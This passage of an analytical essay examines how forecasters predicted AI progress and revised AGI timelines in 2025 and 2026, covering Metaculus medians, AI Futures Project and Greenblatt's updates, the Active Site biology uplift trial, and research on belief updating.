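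These results do not yet settle LEAP's question, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before doing so. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how the superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Under this rule, the experts' 10% for 2027 was too high, even though AI solved a problem within about a year of the survey. Someone who thought AI would never solve one will score well on the 2027 question.

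The 2030 forecast is the fairer test. To count by then, a solution must be published by the end of 2028. At the historical rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of that is about 12%, so the experts' forecast of 20% implied only a modest acceleration. Mayland had expected the other panellists to give more weight to the DeepMind remark, but thought the Clay Institute's rules might explain their lower figures.

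Metaculus forecasters also expected slower progress. The page for isinlor's 2020 question, *next millenium prize problem solved by ai*, lists medians for other questions from before the 2026 proofs. The median forecast for the next Millennium problem to be solved, by any means, was September 2031, based on 61 forecasters. The median for an answer to the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, based on 21. Both groups were small, and the second median probably reflects decades of failure by mathematicians more than expectations about AI.

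Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress, although critics at the time accused him of believing company hype. Todd has long argued that AI is advancing quickly and chose which forecasts to compare, so the ranking of the groups is more useful than the size of the gaps.

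### Errors that come from the tests and the questions

Some of the misses come from changes to the benchmarks after people made their forecasts. In July 2025, OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web pages, so nobody can say exactly how much of that year's rise in scores came from better models.

METR's time horizon has a similar problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its test. On average, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Three doublings on the old version would become a 12-fold increase instead of an 8-fold one, so a forecaster who extended the old trend would seem to have underestimated AI progress. With only seven systems, the true difference between the versions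 could be much smaller.

Forecasters also tend to get questions on which a big surprise is likely. Researchers build benchmarks that current systems fail, which leaves plenty of room for scores to rise. Organisers choose the benchmarks that people care about most, often because developers are working on them. If forecasters had spent the same years predicting self-driving trips, public opinion or supercomputer speeds, they might have overestimated as often as they underestimated.

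The ceiling on a percentage score, by contrast, limits how much forecasters can underestimate a result once the record is high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The record on SWE-bench Verified was 71.7% after o3, so nobody could have underestimated the result by more than about 28 points, whereas forecasters underestimated MATH by almost 38 points in 2022. Smaller errors on older benchmarks are therefore not evidence that forecasters have improved. The ceiling can also be lower than 100%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, about the same as the median forecast.

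### Exponential growth and slow reactions

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that multiplies at a steady rate, often by expecting it to rise by equal amounts instead. For example, a time horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months would reach about 174 hours after four years. Someone who saw it rise by 1.5 hours in the first seven months and expected the same increase every seven months would forecast about 12 hours.

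LEAP's time-horizon medians fit this bias. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the record would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, which implies a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. Members of the public put that date at 2037, which implies a doubling every seven years or more. Superforecasters put it at 2028, which is much closer to a steady trend.

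A shortage of chips or training data could cause a slowdown, and METR may struggle to measure very long tasks. But the implied slowdown is large and would start almost immediately, and experts would need a strong reason to expect that. The AI Digest revenue forecasts fit the bias less well, because many respondents did reason in multiples but chose too small a multiple.

Underreaction to a particular result is harder to separate from these other errors. The best example is the superforecasters' forecasts for MATH after Minerva, but the AI Digest respondents adjusted their forecasts slightly too much after o3. Both models made large gains on a hard mathematics test, from 7% to 50% for Minerva and from 2% to 24% for o3, so a tendency to underreact to strong evidence can't explain the difference.

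The forecasters' starting views might explain why the two groups reacted differently. Tournament superforecasters had earned their title on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is usually wise, and they gave Minerva too little weight. Most AI Digest respondents already believed that AI was about to transform the world, and o3 confirmed what they thought. People may also have learned from the surprises of 2022 and 2023 by the time o3 appeared, as Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd seemed to after a single year. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the same people's forecasts before and after several such jumps.

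## Did forecasts of general AI overreact to model releases in 2025 and 2026?

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and forecasters probably overreacted at some points. General AI, or AGI, is roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, although definitions differ. The reversal alone doesn't prove that forecasters overreacted, because they also received new evidence, rebuilt their models and sometimes changed what they were predicting. Several of them published dated forecasts with reasons, so readers can see why their forecasts changed.

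### How the dates moved

In late 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and o3, its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many people in the industry concluded that general AI was only a few years away. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice non-profit that follows AI closely, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI at the start of 2025 was July 2031. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies fully automate their own research in 2027.

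Over the rest of 2025, many people became less optimistic. Developers had hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would make them good at messier work like booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains also seemed to come from longer thinking time, which developers could not keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips. By January 2026 the Metaculus date was November 2033, 28 months later than it had been a year earlier.

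In December 2025 programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own, and in February Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models on the same day. Copies of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki show a forecast of April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 on 15 March. In under two months, forecasters had reversed half of the previous year's shift to later dates.

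The table compares the Metaculus dates with the medians of two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Their figures up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April figures are based on its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

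| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Metaculus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | July 2031 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | November 2033 |
| March to April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | September 2032 |

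Kokotajlo and Lifland now define general AI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Metaculus question requires a single system that passes several tests, including a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, according to Manifold's prediction-market copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A model release could therefore reasonably change one forecast date more than the other.

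Press reports made the 2025 delay look larger than it was. Several newspapers compared 2027, which the AI Futures Project had considered the most likely year, with a later median. Forecasts of general AI have a long tail of late dates, so the median usually falls after the most likely year. Comparing the two suggests a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

Some of the delay was also due to the passing of time. Suppose a forecaster gave general AI a 5% chance of arriving during 2025. When it didn't, the median had to move to the date by which the forecaster had previously given it a 52.5% chance of arriving. In one capture of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was July 2032, and forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before December 2027 and another 25% to dates after December 2041. On those figures, moving from 50% to 52.5% adds about 5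 to 11 months, a fifth to two-fifths of the 28-month delay.

### What moved Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests that he does not react strongly to each release. His forecasts implied a median of about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and his median reached 2030 by the end of 2020. In December 2022, soon after joining OpenAI, he settled on 2027, and he kept that date for two years while OpenAI released GPT-4 and o1.

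Lifland moved his median forecast earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. He made the first revision after the 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU, which he said he had "badly underestimated". If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. This looks more like underreaction than overreaction, since someone who overreacted to every piece of news would often have to reverse earlier revisions.

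Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later in 2025 largely because they changed their reasoning about the same evidence. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 after Lifland and a colleague argued that there was a substantial gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. In July, Lifland added two years to his forecast after correcting the group's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. According to 80,000 Hours, the group's original model had not accounted for improvements in AI getting harder to find, and including this moved the forecasts one to two years later.

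Correcting an error is not overreaction, but news can affect which arguments a person finds convincing. Kokotajlo thought the argument about benchmarks had probably persuaded him because recent events, such as the smaller gains from larger training runs, had already shaped his intuitions.

In April 2026 both men instead moved their forecasts earlier. They now forecast the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had new results for three models and had switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon test, on which AI progress looked faster. They had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

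Kokotajlo made another change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year. This threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at four months per doubling. His impression of one model may therefore explain up to a third of the 18-month shift, though less if the doublings speed up as AI improves. This part of the April revision looks most like overreaction to a release.

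Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their method in August 2026, and their forecasts barely moved. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave most weight to "coding uplift", a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

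Long extrapolations of this kind are sensitive to small changes in the estimated rate, which forecasters have to estimate from the last few results. A forecast date can therefore jump by months even if the forecaster handles each new figure correctly. The same update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down.

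The three forecasters also admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their estimates. That bias would make forecasts too stable, the opposite of overreaction.

### The revision of November 2026

METR then estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a pace that high by November.

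All of the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the best human researchers without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

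When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, a large revision is reasonable, because the model may well be wrong. But METR's estimate was rough, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The lower figure would have been much less surprising under the August model. By Bayes' rule, the revised forecast should therefore be a compromise between the model's prediction and the new estimate.

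The group's most dramatic calculation relied heavily on the new estimate. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of these rely on what AI companies and their staff report about their own productivity, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

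The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the revisions went in the right direction, but worried that some people were overreacting. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was slightly less than 50% likely. He also thought that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. On this view, a large jump in November came partly from underreaction earlier in the year.

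### Greenblatt's forecasts before and after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained his revisions in more detail than most. At the start of 2025 he thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year. One sign would have been a model with a time horizon of 8 hours at a 50% success rate by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, but no model had reached that. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically.

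Progress had therefore been about 50% faster than its historical rate, but he suspected that o3 had caused a one-time jump. For the next two years he forecast a doubling time of 170 days, about halfway between the 2025 rate and the historical one. At that rate, he calculated, AI would need about four years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. That is about 8.6 doublings, which would take 3.2 years at the 2025 rate and 4.9 years at the historical one, so the choice of rate changes the forecast by more than a year and a half.

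Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He lowered his probability that this would happen by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, which makes sense because one year's progress is better evidence about the near future than about the distant future.

A drop from 25% to 15% can be rational even though progress was faster than the historical rate, if he had allowed for even faster progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he started 2025 with a one-in-four chance of the very fast progress he described. If it happened, he would give automation by 2029 a 55% chance, and if it didn't, 15%. His starting forecast would then be 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%, and he would be right to lower it to 15% when the very fast progress didn't happen.

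A reader objected that Greenblatt might be updating too much on the release of a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run while it continued to develop better models. In a reply recorded by Redwood Research, Greenblatt said the update was mostly not from GPT-5 and that the release had only prompted him to write up his views on the year so far. On social media, however, Greenblatt (2025) named GPT-5 being "slightly below trend" as one of two causes of the update, along with the lack of fast progress in 2025. GPT-5 seems to have influenced him somewhat, but the doubling times he used came from a long series of models.

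Greenblatt reversed the change in spring 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, the same deadline as before, at just under 30%. Greenblatt said that one strong model would not have changed his forecast much, but Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model that exceeded his expectations, and then Anthropic had released another. Models had also completed programming projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, and now thought they were about 20 times as long.

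He also listed evidence against the change, such as the models' poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than their other abilities. He raised his estimate of how fast AI had improved in 2025, because the time horizon had doubled about every 105 days over the whole year, compared with the 135 days he had measured by August. In hindsight, his August forecast gave the recent trend too little weight.

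The size of the second revision is harder to defend. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt initially put his median for full automation at about early 2031. A reader pointed out that this was two years earlier than his post after GPT-5 had implied. Yet at the latest doubling rate, AI would reach month-long tasks only about six months sooner than in that post. Greenblatt replied that he now expected AI to speed up its own development more, and the doublings to get faster sooner. After rechecking his numbers, he moved his forecast slightly later and said his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

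### When everyone moves the same way

In spring 2026, someone who follows these forecasts plotted the predictions of people who had forecast the arrival of general AI at least twice, including only those who gave specific dates and some indication of their uncertainty. During 2025, most of them moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

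This comparison has an advantage over the Metaculus median, which can change because different people are forecasting, even if no individual has changed their mind. But the plot treated "superhuman coder" and "99% of remote work" as roughly the same milestone, and some people changed their own definition between forecasts. Its maker also had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. Selection bias may matter even more, because someone whose forecast hasn't changed since January has little reason to publish it again in April.

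These judgements were also not independent, because the forecasters had seen the same models and METR results and read one another's work. Kokotajlo moved his date in August 2025 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and the AI Futures Project gives some weight to what researchers at AI companies expect.

The LEAP panel asked the same people the same question twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact, experts' average answer rose by 0.20 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. These are small changes for a period in which prominent forecasters moved their dates by years. These changes and the shifts in dates can't be compared exactly, since a point on the impact scale doesn't correspond to any number of years. A small average change can also hide large individual changes that cancel out.

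The panel's forecasts may have been stable because its members reacted too little to model releases, while commentators who write about AI every week reacted too much. In the same period, the panel's members expected METR's time horizon to grow much more slowly than it did.

### Were the reversals mistakes?

The best evidence of overreaction is that forecasts changed direction while measured progress didn't. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. The index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024, and didn't slow in late 2025. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on the existing trend, although the public saw it as a flop.

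Some arguments for delay also turned out to be weaker than they seemed. One was that longer thinking time had made the best models too expensive to improve much further. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Another relied on an estimate, based on thin data about o1 and o3, that the new training method was a millionth as efficient as the old one. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours concluded that the swing towards calm in 2025 had probably gone too far, and the swing back was probably going too far as well.

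Steady progress on benchmarks can justify a sudden change in a forecast. Suppose a programming project has 50 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the project 8% of the time. At 98% it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61%. A small, predictable improvement can therefore turn a tool that people don't trust with a project into one they use every day. A forecaster who didn't know what level of reliability this required would learn a lot from seeing a model reach it.

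Later evidence has also supported the forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2026 more than those who moved them later in 2025. In Todd's comparison, most groups had expected too little progress, while developments that AI company leaders predicted in six months tended to take 6 to 18. If this pattern holds, the shifts to later dates in 2025 were the larger overreaction, and much of the movement in 2026 corrected them. Some individual changes in 2026 still look too large, such as Greenblatt's two-year shift and the February 2027 date from the filtered simulations.

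### Which tests could settle it

The belief-movement test could in principle be run on Greenblatt's forecasts for the end of 2028, because he gave a probability for nearly the same question each time. Going from 25% to 15% and then to about 29% gives a total movement of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. His uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21, so the movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by about 0.05. This points toward overreaction, but the test's recommended minimum is a total movement of 3, which would take about a hundred records like his. The test would also count his admitted instability as overreaction.

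For forecasts of dates, the squared changes should add up to the fall in the forecast's variance. The Metaculus date moved 28 months later and then 14 months earlier, and the squares of those changes add up to about 6.8 squared years. If the middle half of the distribution spans 14 years, as in the capture of the Metaculus page, its standard deviation is at least about 10 years. A fall of only four months in that standard deviation would account for all of the movement, so by this standard the swing in the aggregate was very small.

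The squared changes in Kokotajlo's medians between January 2025 and April 2026 add up to about 6 squared years. That much movement would be normal if his standard deviation fell from 5 years to about 4.4 over the period, or from 3 years to about 1.7. His medians alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Researchers could also check whether one revision predicts the next, which they can do before anyone knows when general AI will arrive. If forecasters overreact, a revision to a later date should tend to be followed by one to an earlier date. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records show one such reversal, around the start of 2026, but within each year most of their revisions went in the same direction. Their forecasts would therefore show signs of overreaction if compared a year apart, but signs of underreaction if compared every three months.

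The error-on-revision test can't be applied until general AI arrives, and its arrival will provide only one outcome for all of these forecasters. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, everyone who pushed their forecast back in 2025 will have revised in the wrong direction, including those who reasoned well from what they knew. If the companies still haven't done so by the end of 2028, the forecasts of November 2026 will look excessive, but Greenblatt's 29% is compatible with either result.

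## What do forecasters do when they are told the result?

When forecasters learn a result, they usually change their forecast of the thing it measured a lot and their forecasts of related events much less. Researchers can observe this by recording people's forecasts, revealing the outcome and asking the same people again. This avoids a problem with published AI timelines, which is that forecasters choose when to revise them and which reasons to mention. Other researchers ask people in advance how a particular result would change their minds, but people don't always respond to the result as they predicted.

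### Predicting the Active Site trial

In summer 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

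At Active Site's request, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

| Group | Success with the internet only | Success with the internet and AI |
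|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Luck could explain the miss for the internet group, where 5 of 76 people succeeded. If their true success rate had been 12%, a result that low would occur about 9% of the time. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the AI group, where 4 of 77 people succeeded. The chance of a result that low would be less than one in a million if the true rate had been 27%, and about 0.4% if it had been the superforecasters' forecast of 16%.

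The trial measured how often novices succeed much more precisely than how much AI helps them. The median forecasts imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an observed ratio of 0.79, but so few people succeeded that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Pooling the data from all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model raised the central estimate for the core tasks to 1.32.

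The virologists' median forecasts of 30% and 40% imply a ratio of 1.33. So they may have estimated AI's effect best, even though their forecasts of success rates were the least accurate. The superforecasters did well mainly because they expected most novices to fail. With only 17 virologists, some of the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

### The second survey

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered another one. By then they knew the trial's results and had seen one another's forecasts. Most lowered their forecasts for future trials. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and half of the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%.

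These forecasts are very close to the latest result. Under beta-binomial updating, 4 successes in 77 attempts would lower a forecast from 27% to 7% only if the starting belief had the weight of about seven earlier attempts. Giving it so little weight is defensible, because earlier trials of this kind in real laboratories had ten participants or fewer. But the calculation assumes a fixed success rate, and the question was about newer models. Forecasters who expected similarly slow gains on AI benchmarks have usually been wrong.

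*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks they could do at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, so it would also have been wrong to conclude more broadly that AI gives novices little help with biology.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a much rarer event. In both surveys, forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

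By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who goes from 0.3% to 0.2% is treating the trial's result as about 1.5 times as likely if no such outbreak happens as if one does. That seems reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 0.3% came from risks unrelated to AI helping novices. If the trial persuaded a forecaster to cut the other half by two-thirds, the total would fall to 0.2%. Someone who thought almost all of the risk came from laboratory accidents would have little reason to change their estimate.

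It is less clear that the trial's result caused the change. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, who should have had the least to learn from it. Six of them (40%) lowered their outbreak forecasts, eight kept them and one raised them. The same share of the other 50 people lowered theirs. The most accurate group's median forecast also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

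Some people may have lowered their estimates because they saw others' lower estimates, or because of other news in those three months. Seeing one another's forecasts could also explain why the range of outbreak estimates narrowed so much in the second survey. To separate these influences, researchers would have to show some forecasters only the result and others only their colleagues' forecasts.

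### A threshold that AI reached years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey about the same kind of risk, produced the opposite surprise. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems with virology experiments.

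Most respondents thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that tests within months of the survey showed OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. The experts' own conditional forecast implied that, if nothing else had changed, they should then have raised their estimate about fivefold.

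The later Active Site panel gives a rough idea of whether this kind of revision happened. Its first median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the experts' original figure, although it defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. But the two panels may have had few members in common, so the comparison can't show that anyone broke a promise to revise. The later panel may also have expected better safeguards. In the 2025 survey, the median expert's forecast was only 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

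Another explanation is that the experts had imagined a more capable AI when they made the conditional forecast. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists in the 2030s probably pictures a system that is also much better at everything else. When a model passed the test in 2025, forecasters also learned that it still had many weaknesses. Under Bayes' rule, they should use both facts, so a rise to less than 1.5% could be rational. The conditional forecast would then have been a poor guide to how forecasters should react, even if the experts had reasoned well when they made it.

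### Asking in advance what would change a forecast

Conditional forecasts are useful despite this problem because they can show which results are worth waiting for. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters about risks from AI and used their answers to write 75 forecasting questions. They wanted questions whose answers would tell people a lot about the larger dispute.

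In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would contain as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. They measured progress by how much more computing power developers would have needed to get the same improvement without better algorithms.

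The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The expert median rose to 20.5% and the superforecaster median to 18%, so this result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. But both groups said that a score above the human level on RE-Bench, which uses research tasks of about a day, would give them little information. Many of them already expected AI to reach that score by 2027, and a fully expected result should not change a forecast.

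Researchers can also check whether one person's answers are consistent, because an overall forecast should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely the person thinks each condition is. A superforecaster who says 8% overall and 18% if AI outperforms researchers can give that condition at most about a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. An expert who says 20% and 20.5% must either be nearly sure that AI will meet the condition or think it makes little difference. The check is more useful for individuals than for group medians, which could change with one or two different participants in groups this small.

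Superforecasters and experts agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. The median superforecaster gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of global energy use in one year. The experts' medians were all above 18%. When METR asked both groups to suppose that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, their forecasts rose by similar proportions and the gap remained. Tripling a 0.5% forecast gives only 1.5%, so the two groups can respond to a dramatic result in the same way and still disagree widely.

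### Whether people react as they said they would

A rational person who learns a fact, and nothing else, should make the same forecast they would have made by supposing the fact was true. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) describes this equality as the Bayesian benchmark for comparing the two forecasts.

People do not always give the same estimate when they learn a result as when they only suppose it. In an experiment reported in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012), 60 Princeton University students estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular states in the 1992 US presidential election. One group had no further information, and their estimates averaged 51%. A second group, who supposed that Clinton had the same result in another state, averaged 53%. The remaining students, who watched the experimenter look up the other state's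 real result on a website, averaged 64%.

Learning a result moved the students' estimates by 13 percentage points, while supposing it moved them by 2. Those who learned the result were also more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.18 against 0.25 for those who only supposed it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to fully imagine what it would be like to believe something. If this applies to AI, surveys that use conditional forecasts will understate how important results later turn out to be.

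Professionals who had more time and information did better. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, analysed answers from 1,096 psychologists who estimated how likely it was that some published effects were more than trivially small, before other laboratories repeated the original studies with large samples. A randomly chosen group also read how the new studies would work and predicted how they would react to six possible results. All the psychologists gave new estimates 1 to 1.5 years later, after seeing the real results but without a reminder of their earlier answers.

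On average, the psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had predicted. Whether the results were unexpected also made no difference, according to UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021). This is encouraging for conditional forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were right, because McDiarmid found that the psychologists changed their estimates too little.

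McDiarmid calculated how much the psychologists should have moved by treating each person's starting belief as a bell curve and averaging it with the new evidence, weighting each by its precision. Suppose a psychologist thinks an effect size is 0.25 and is 85% sure that it is larger than 0.1, the cutoff for a "trivial" effect. A large new study then estimates it at 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The study's estimate is much more precise than the psychologist's belief, so the average is close to 0.05 and the 85% should fall to 27%. The calculation assumes that the psychologist trusts the new study completely, so someone with good reasons to doubt it could move less.

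In a similar project, scientists seem to have made the opposite mistake and changed their beliefs too much. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons questioned scientists who were helping to repeat earlier studies. The scientists reported their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own results and after seeing everyone else's. When a result was not statistically significant, their confidence in the original claim fell sharply, and the size of the measured effect made little difference.

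Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with the Active Site trial. Its main comparison was not statistically significant, but the pooled estimate put the probability that AI helped with the core tasks at about 78%. A forecaster who remembers only "no significant difference" will be too confident that AI made no difference.

### When people see only half of the comparison

People can also misjudge a result that they experience themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task.

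| Estimate of AI's effect on the time taken | Change |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, from a description of the trial | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, from a description of the trial | 38% less |
| The programmers, before starting | 24% less |
| The programmers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

By the end, the programmers' average estimate had moved only 4 points towards a result that was 43 points away. Nobody had told them the result, so the small change doesn't show that they refused to accept the evidence. They knew how long each task had taken, but not how long it would have taken the other way. Each programmer completed only about 15 tasks, and a difference of 19% is hard to notice among tasks that take anything from minutes to hours.

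The programmers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. A person can therefore get useful feedback on every task, learn to predict task lengths well and still be wrong about whether AI helps.

Hong and colleagues found that, between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, novices who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while novices without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Most of the novices could see that they were failing, whereas the programmers finished their tasks and may have given AI some of the credit. The novices without AI had no bad experiences with it to correct their expectations.

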